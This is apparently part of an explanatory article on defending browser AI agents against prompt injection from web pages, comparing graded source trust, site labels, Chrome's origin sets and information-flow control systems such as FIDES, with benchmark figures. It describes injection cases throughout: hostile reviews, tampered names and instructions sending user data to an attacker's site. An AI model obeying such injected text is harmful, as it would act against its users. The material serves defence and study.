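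Nikolić and colleagues found the same weakness on GitLab when they assumed the attacker controlled every answer and used a model to search for attacks. Most of the attacks only wasted the agent's effort, but two were security problems because the agent could act on the wrong project or give the wrong person access to the right one. In practice, the attacker would have to guess the user's task and fit the manipulation into a project name or username. The researchers suggest asking about all the candidates at once and treating two positive answers as a sign of tampering.

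The SA-CUA paper argues that a single yes-or-no value can be enough to send an agent down a harmful path. It proposes checking a value against an independent source before the agent acts on it. A component without access to the value works out what it should be, and ordinary code compares the two.

For example, a user wants a Python package that prints coloured text, and a forum post recommends one called termcolor. If the planning model already knows that termcolor does this, the names match and the agent can use it. An attacker who changes the name in the post can make the check fail but can't make the agent use a different package. On one of the paper's benchmarks, no attack succeeded against the system, and it completed 86.2% of tasks, compared with 18.5% for a system whose planning model never sees the screen.

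This check would work for a hotel's address, which the agent can compare with a trusted map, but not for how noisy the rooms are, because the agent has no independent source for that.

### Labels that sites can supply

Nikolić and colleagues want websites to mark trust boundaries in their own code, much as they already set content security policies. Their prototype uses an attribute they invented, `data-untrusted`. OpenAI asks site owners to add accessibility labels for its Atlas browser, but those labels describe an element's purpose, not who wrote it.

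The closest thing to an owner's label in current browsers is `untrustedContentHint`, a flag in WebMCP, the draft that lets pages offer tools to agents. Google (2026) recommends that site owners add it to any tool that returns user-generated or external data. Chromium (2026), the open-source project behind Chrome, defines it as an optional yes-or-no flag for the tool's output. If a booking site has one tool that returns both prices and reviews, the site can't flag only the reviews unless it moves them to a separate tool.

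The flag also does nothing for the text on an ordinary page. In the minutes of an August 2026 meeting at W3C, the web's main standards body, the chair of the group behind WebMCP describes "more HTML semantics" as a different, complementary problem (*WebML CG Teleconference*, 2026). At that time, W3C's architecture and privacy reviewers had not yet delivered their verdicts on WebMCP, and a description of its security threats was still in progress.

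The Web Machine Learning Community Group's draft, *WebMCP*, is not a W3C standard or on the track to become one. According to the unofficial guide *WebMCP*, Chrome and Edge already offer it as a trial and ChatGPT's desktop application supports it, while the makers of Firefox and Safari are still discussing their positions.

In separate guidance for agent developers, Google (2026) recommends putting flagged output between markers, or encoding it, and instructing the model to treat it as data. Google's sample instruction classifies everything that WebMCP returns as untrusted, with or without the flag. The documentation for agent-browser, a tool that lets agents control a browser, similarly treats labels from a page as clues about where text came from, and does not let them override the user's permissions or the need for confirmation.

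This caution is sensible, because the site supplies both the content and the label. W3C's *Privacy and security considerations for WebMCP* points out that an injection in a tool's output can come from the website itself or from untrusted content on it. The label helps with the second case if the site owner is honest, but a dishonest owner can leave it off.

### What would make owners label honestly

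Google tells owners that the flag helps protect their site's integrity. Honest sites have good reason to use it, since a hijacked agent often acts within the user's account on the site. A booking site, for example, would have to deal with false bookings and refunds.

But honest labels could also cost a site money. If agents skip marked descriptions, a booking site that marks its hotels' descriptions may lose bookings to a competitor that doesn't. The conflict is worse for sponsored listings, because the site has taken money to get them noticed.

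Developers can reduce these conflicts by having agents treat all unlabeled text as untrusted. A site owner then gains nothing by failing to label text. This default also gives other people a reason to fake the label that marks text as the owner's, so somebody has to check it.

Some labels are easy to check automatically. For example, a WebMCP tool can declare that it only reads data. Lee and colleagues designed an extension of the standard in which the browser watches what the tool does. If the tool sends a network request or changes the page in a way it did not declare, the browser lowers the tool's trust label. The browser can't check authorship this way, because a sentence looks the same to it whoever wrote it.

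An outside tester could check a site's authorship labels by posting a harmless review and seeing where it appears. If it appears in a region marked as the owner's, the label is wrong, at least under SA-CUA's definition. Testing sponsored listings this way would require buying one. A developer could also compare a site's labels with boundaries inferred from its structure, and ignore the labels of any site that fails these checks.

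Most small site owners will probably never write labels themselves. Search Engine Journal's *WebMCP Connects AI Agents To Actions Inside Websites* reports that in August 2026 Shopify, which runs online shops for other businesses, had ten WebMCP tools live on every shop that uses its standard template system. Shopify chose the initial tools and wrote their descriptions. A company that supplies the review section for thousands of sites could mark it as user content in the same way, and would have less reason than any single shop to pass the reviews off as the owner's text. However, a labeling mistake by that company would affect all of those sites.

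## What a trust level should allow an agent to do

A reputation score of 8 out of 10 has no effect until the harness has a rule about what an agent may do at 8 but not at 4. It is therefore clearer to define a trust level by the permissions that come with it. Five permissions cover most of what an agent does with web content:

- open a page without asking the user
- rely on the page for an answer
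- read it while private data is in the context
- click and type there
- send data there

An agent should rely on a page only if its content is true, read it with access to private data only if the page is safe to read, and send data only to a suitable recipient. Even opening a page can reveal information about the user through the page's address. In an example from OpenAI, opening a link to a car search service tells the service that the user lives in London. Clicking and typing can make changes in any account where the user is signed in.

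### A policy for the Lisbon agent

The policy in this table is invented for the Lisbon agent and doesn't come from any product or paper.

| Source | Open without asking | Rely on for an answer | Read with private data in context | Click and type | Send data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Booking site's own text | Yes | Prices and terms | Name and dates only | Yes, for this booking | Name and dates; card if the user confirms |
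| Guests' reviews on that site | Yes | Noise, if several guests agree | No | No | No |
| City council's site | Yes | Tourist tax | No | Links only | No |
| Unknown guesthouse's site | Yes, signed out | Its own prices | No | If the user approves | If the user confirms each item |
| Site on a security blocklist | No | No | No | No | No |

Where the fourth column has "No" for a page the agent may open, a separate model that doesn't have the user's details reads the text and returns a short answer, much as in the masking method. The card number never has to enter any model's context, because ordinary software can fill it in once the user confirms. Similarly, according to Parker, Chrome's agent can ask to sign in to a site but has no direct access to the stored password.

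No single score could reproduce this table. The council is a better source on the tourist tax than the booking site, but it has no reason to receive the user's name. The guesthouse is unknown, yet it is the best source on its own prices. The permissions also depend on the task. If the user had asked the agent to pay the tourist tax, the council's site would need some of the user's data.

An agent may need stricter permissions even on a reputable site. Chrome keeps a list of sensitive sites, such as those for banking and medical records, and its agent must ask the user before visiting one. People trust their bank's website more than most, but an agent's mistake there can do far more harm.

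### The case for grading sources

The argument for graded trust starts from the fact that some sites are riskier than others. Khodayari and colleagues found lower injection rates on the most popular domains and comparatively low rates on banking and air travel sites.

The second premise is that caution makes an agent less useful. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (2026) found that user-generated pages made up between 16.7% and 23.4% of the addresses that three open-source research systems retrieved, so banning them would remove up to almost a quarter of what these systems find. Mandatory approvals also tire users, as *APPA* (2026) warns.

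The third premise is that the same precaution prevents more harm where the risk is higher. If one page in 1,000 is hostile, a user who is asked to approve every page sees about 1,000 prompts for each chance to stop an attack, compared with about 100,000 if one page in 100,000 is hostile. Developers should therefore apply the strictest precautions to the riskiest sources and let the agent work more freely elsewhere.

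The best reply is that approving a site can attract attackers, so the low attack rate that justified the approval may not last. A site's grade also averages over text by different authors, as in the invented example of the mixed site. Caution still has drawbacks, but these two problems make a good record a poor reason to drop protections against hostile text.

### The case for distrusting every page

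The opposing argument has four premises:

1. Any page may carry hostile text, even on a respected site.
2. Neither a model nor a filter can reliably recognise that text.
3. One successful attack may be enough to cause serious harm.
4. Attackers choose where to put their text, and they gain most where agents are least careful.

The conclusion is that an agent should treat the text of every page as untrusted, whatever grade the source has.

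In its guidance for developers, Google warns that tools on otherwise trustworthy sites may return malicious instructions in user comments, which supports the first premise. OpenAI compares detecting an injection to detecting a lie, which fits the second.

Willison (2025) argues in *Dane Stuckey (OpenAI CISO) on prompt injection risks for ChatGPT Atlas* that stopping 99% of attacks is a failing grade in application security, because a motivated attacker will look for the 1% that work. But the harm a successful attack causes depends on what the agent can do. If an agent can only write summaries, an injection can make it write a false one but can't make it pay anybody.

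The fourth premise is plausible but has little evidence to support it. OpenAI expects a browser agent to become a more valuable target as it helps with more tasks. But the lower injection rates on popular domains are evidence against the premise, at least for pages that don't require a login.

The best reply to this argument is that an agent that distrusts all pages equally has no basis for choosing between them. The Lisbon agent still has to decide which of two tourist tax figures to report and which site should receive the card number. If it treated a counterfeit shop and the real one alike, it would have to refuse both or be willing to pay either. Uniform distrust is therefore a good rule for deciding whether a page may instruct the agent, but a poor one for deciding which facts to believe or where to send data.

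### How Microsoft and OpenAI combine the two

Microsoft used both approaches in the 2025 preview of its Edge agent. A curated list controlled which sites the agent could visit, but the agent still treated all data from those sites as untrusted, with no relaxation of checks.

Some limits applied on every site. The agent could not download files, choose files from the user's computer, start other applications or grant a site access to the camera. The same limits would have applied whether the agent read a hostile review on a curated site or an unknown one.

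OpenAI's advice for its Atlas browser relied more on the user's judgement. In October 2025, the company's chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, recommended "logged out mode" for tasks that don't involve the user's accounts. In this mode, the agent has no access to the user's credentials. He considered "logged in mode" most appropriate for "well-scoped actions on very trusted sites". For example, he said that asking the agent to add ingredients to a shopping cart is generally safer than asking it to review the user's emails and take whatever actions are needed.

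The risk in Stuckey's example depends on the task as much as on the site. An email provider may be very trustworthy, but strangers write many of the messages, and an instruction as broad as "whatever actions are needed" could let an attacker steer the agent into many different actions. The passages Willison quotes don't explain how to tell whether a site is "very trusted". Willison likes the logged-out mode but thinks leaving such security decisions to users puts an unfair burden on them.

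He also tried "Watch Mode", which is supposed to pause the agent on a sensitive site when the user looks away. It did not seem to switch on for GitHub or an online bank. That was one informal test just after launch, so it doesn't show how Atlas behaves now.

The Lisbon agent could follow Stuckey's advice by comparing hotels while signed out and signing in to the booking site only for the final step. An injection in a review would then have no account to act on when the agent read it, but it could still cause harm if it stayed in the agent's context after the agent signed in.

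### Permission by relevance in Chrome

Google's design for Chrome grants permission according to the task. Parker calls the mechanism Agent Origin Sets. For each session, Chrome's design has two sets of origins. The agent may read content from read-only origins, and it may read, click and type on read-writable ones. The process works as follows:

1. The planning model proposes an origin that it wants to use for the user's task.
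2. A separate gating function, which does not see web content, decides whether the origin is relevant and which permission it gets.
3. Chrome withholds content from origins outside both sets, including frames within a permitted page.
4. If the agent wants to move to a new origin, or a page tries to take it to one, another model checks whether the move is relevant.
5. A fixed rule also restricts addresses written by the model to known public ones, much like OpenAI's check.

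In the Lisbon task, the booking site could be read-writable and the council's site read-only, while an advertiser's origin would be in neither set. If the council's site contained a hostile instruction to enter the user's name on `attacker.example`, the gating function should refuse the new origin because booking a room doesn't require it.

The gating function checks whether a site is relevant to the task, not whether it is honest, so it might let an agent booking a room visit a counterfeit booking site unless Chrome's separate scam detection caught it. The sets also can't stop a hostile review on a genuine booking site from misdirecting the agent within that site, because the review and the booking form share an origin.

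Iqbal studied 1,270 pages and found that the browser's attribution by origin missed 58.7% of the elements that third parties had created or changed, because their scripts write directly into the site's own page. At least one such element appeared on 86% of the pages, and 65% had a missed element that could take the agent to another page. Most of these elements are probably harmless, but a permission granted to the site's origin covers all of them.

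Parker wrote in December 2025 that Chrome's first version of the design tracked only the read-writable set. It therefore limited where the agent could act but lacked the separate control over what it could read. Bloomberg's *Google Chrome’s AI Agent Can Now Browse Web on Behalf of Users* (2026) reported that Google launched the agent, called auto browse, in January 2026. In August, Berschadski's *Future Mode Part 2* (2026) again described limiting the agent to relevant origins but did not mention the two sets, so it is unclear whether Google has added the separate control over reading.

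### Labels that stay with the text

Origin sets control which sites an agent can use, but the agent combines text from several sites in one context. After the agent reads a stranger's review, its next click on the booking site may depend on that review. A permission for the booking site alone cannot account for this.

Information-flow control attaches labels to data and passes them on to everything derived from it. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) applies this older security technique to agents in a system called FIDES. Each piece of data has an integrity label, which records whether an untrusted party could have influenced it, and a confidentiality label, which records who may read it.

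With two integrity levels, T for trusted and U for untrusted, the rule for combining data is

T ⊔ T = T, T ⊔ U = U, U ⊔ U = U

A result that depends on several inputs takes the lowest trust level among them, so a summary of twenty documents is untrusted if one of them is an untrusted review. For confidentiality, only people who may read every input may read the result. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* gives the example of a user, Alex, whose agent has read one email shared with Priya and another shared with Marco. Only Alex may read a reply based on both, so the agent can't send it to Marco without asking.

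FIDES checks these labels in ordinary code before each tool call. Under one policy, an action with consequences may go ahead only if the decision to take it and its details both come from trusted data. Another policy lets a tool send data only to people who are allowed to read it. Developers can also set separate rules for each detail, such as requiring a message's recipient to come from trusted data while allowing its text to come from a web search.

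Suppose the user asks the Lisbon agent to book Pensão Aurora unless guests complain about noise at night. An ordinary agent with label checks puts the reviews into its context. FIDES instead stores the reviews in a variable, a named container whose contents stay outside the planning model's context.

| Step | Ordinary agent's context | FIDES agent's context |
|---|---|---|
| The user makes the request | Trusted | Trusted |
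| The tool returns the reviews | Untrusted | Trusted, because the reviews stay in a variable |
| An isolated model checks for complaints about noise | Not needed | Trusted, because its "no" goes into another variable |
| The agent looks at the answer | Not needed | Untrusted, but only through a yes or no |
| The agent tries to book | Blocked | Blocked by the strict policy, allowed by one that accepts yes-or-no answers |

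The last row depends on an exception proposed by Costa and colleagues that lets a policy accept a yes-or-no answer from an untrusted source. They did not test these restricted answers, and a hostile review can still cause a false "no", as it can with masking.

CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025) similarly separates the planner from untrusted data. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) explains that CaMeL keeps control flow, the order of the agent's steps, apart from the data those steps process. According to *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, a CaMeL plan can't depend on results the agent obtains along the way. FIDES lets the agent open a variable and read the text, but the agent's context then becomes untrusted and it loses some permissions.

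Someone still has to assign the first labels. Microsoft and GitHub label material from public code repositories as untrusted and material from private ones as trusted. These labels depend only on the source, so they can be wrong, because an employee may paste a stranger's text into a private repository. For the web, it is safer to start by labelling every page untrusted. If a developer labelled an approved booking site as trusted, a guest's review there could influence a payment without triggering the integrity check.

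FIDES is now part of Microsoft's Agent Framework, a software kit for building agents. In the framework's documentation, Microsoft criticises hand-written allowlists because they can fail silently. An allowlist specifies exactly which domains an agent may visit, but it can't track whether text from one of them has influenced a payment.

### What the labels cost

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 user tasks in simulated office, travel, banking and Slack environments. An ordinary GPT-4o agent with no defence was vulnerable to 152 attacks. When FIDES hid untrusted text in variables but did not enforce its policies, 21 attacks succeeded because the agent could still open the variables. No attacks succeeded when FIDES also enforced its policies.

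The zero depends on correct labels. The researchers labelled a field as untrusted if any of the benchmark's attacks used it, so the labels covered every place an attack would appear. A developer whose agent reads the open web doesn't know in advance where attacks will appear.

The table shows how many tasks the agents completed when there was no attack.

| Agent with GPT-4o | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
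|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no policy checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary, with policy checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES, with policy checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

Average task completion across the four environments fell from 84% for the unprotected agent to 50% for FIDES. The paper's introduction reports a loss of only 6.3% from hiding text, but its detailed GPT-4o results show a loss of 23.7 percentage points even before the policy checks. Many of the failures were by design. For instance, several banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the policy forbids when the file is untrusted.

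Other failures came from the model's trouble with variables. In the travel environment, the policies allowed many actions even after the agent had read untrusted text, so they didn't reduce the number of tasks the ordinary agent completed, but FIDES still failed many. With OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model, in place of GPT-4o, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks instead of 41%. Newer models may reduce these failures further, but they can't complete a task that the policy forbids.

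*Optimizing Agent Planning*, by several of the same researchers, puts the loss for systems such as FIDES and CaMeL at up to 30% on this benchmark. It also argues that the usual comparison is unfair because it lets the ordinary agent act without approval, while products often ask the user before consequential actions. When nobody can approve actions, an ordinary agent with o3-mini completes 24.3% of tasks and FIDES completes 50.1%. PRUDENTIA, a newer version that takes the policies into account when planning, completes 59.1%.

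Labels can also reduce the number of approvals. With o3-mini, the ordinary agent needed an average of 48.2 approvals per benchmark run for the tasks it completed, and FIDES needed 18.8. PRUDENTIA can ask the user to vouch for a piece of text once. If an email contains ten jobs for the agent, the user can approve the email instead of each job, but may vouch for a hidden instruction without seeing it.

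PRUDENTIA did much better on WASP, the benchmark with simulated Reddit and GitLab sites. It blocked every attack, needed no approvals and completed at least as many tasks as the ordinary agent. But the tasks were to comment or upvote, which the agent could do without reading the posts. The Lisbon agent has a harder job because the user wants to know what the guests wrote.

In a long task, labels that can only become stricter may also prevent an agent from taking important actions for the rest of the session once it has read a stranger's text directly. *APPA* addresses this by letting the agent inspect untrusted data in a confined side process that doesn't affect its main context. The system scored between 64.2% and 91% on its measure of usefulness, and no attack succeeded in 1,320 protected runs. These results apply only to the attacks and policies tested.

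*The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) reports that existing methods of tracking labels can also slow agents down substantially, and it calls for clear rules on when software may safely relax a label.

### How often an attack would succeed

Even when few pages are hostile, attacks can succeed regularly if agents read a lot. Suppose a company's agents open 500,000 pages a day, 1.1 in 100,000 of those pages are hostile, and 1% of the attacks succeed. An attack would then succeed about once every 18 days on average. All three inputs are invented, and the rate of hostile pages is the same one used for passages on the mixed site.

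- hostile pages opened: 500,000 × 0.000011 = 5.5 a day
- successful attacks: 5.5 × 0.01 = 0.055 a day
- average time between successes: 1 ÷ 0.055 ≈ 18 days

The company would therefore see about 20 successful attacks a year. If 10,000 users share the 500,000 pages equally, each user's agent opens 50 a day, and an attack on it would succeed about once in 500 years. A user could reasonably accept this risk, but the company that runs the agents could not.

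On the live web, Khodayari and colleagues found about 0.8 hostile pages in 100,000, and models followed 1.1% to 3.9% of the injections. Those rates give a similar result, with the company's agents following an injection about once every 6 to 23 days. But few of those injections aimed to steal anything, and the models only summarised pages, so the figures don't predict how often an agent would carry out a harmful action.

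The company could halve its exposure by keeping agents away from the riskier sites, or it could limit what a successful attack can do. Suppose each success makes an agent pay 2,000 euros to a fraudster. The Lisbon user wants three nights at less than 150 euros each, so the harness could refuse any total above 450 euros without blocking a booking the user would want. If all 20 attacks hit tasks with this budget, the yearly losses would be:

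| Measure | Successes a year | Loss per success | Yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 20 | €2,000 | €40,000 |
| Half the exposure | 10 | €2,000 | €20,000 |
| Spending limit | 20 | €450 | €9,000 |
| Both | 10 | €450 | €4,500 |

Halving exposure would save as much as halving the loss per successful attack. The spending limit saves more in this example because it cuts that loss by more than three quarters. It is also more dependable, because attackers can reach the agents again by moving to sites the agents still visit, but they can't raise a limit that ordinary code enforces. The limit would be less useful for a task without a clear budget, such as buying office supplies throughout the year.

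In *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection*, OpenAI makes a similar argument using the example of a customer service worker who can give refunds. The employer expects some customers to mislead the worker, so its systems limit how much the worker can refund. OpenAI says an attack needs a source, which is a way to influence the agent, and a sink, which is an action that becomes dangerous in the wrong context. An allowlist removes some sources, and a spending limit makes a sink less dangerous.

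A limit on each payment doesn't limit the number of payments. If all 500,000 pages came from the invented hotel site where one visit in five encountered a hostile review, 1,000 attacks a day would succeed at the same 1% rate, and at 450 euros each the company could lose 450,000 euros a day. It would also need a limit on the total that all its agents can pay to a new recipient, and a way to stop the agents when many of them suddenly try to pay the same recipient.

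The harm from stolen data is harder to limit because one copy of a passport number may be enough for fraud. The harness can keep the number out of the agent's context and enter it only into forms the user has approved.
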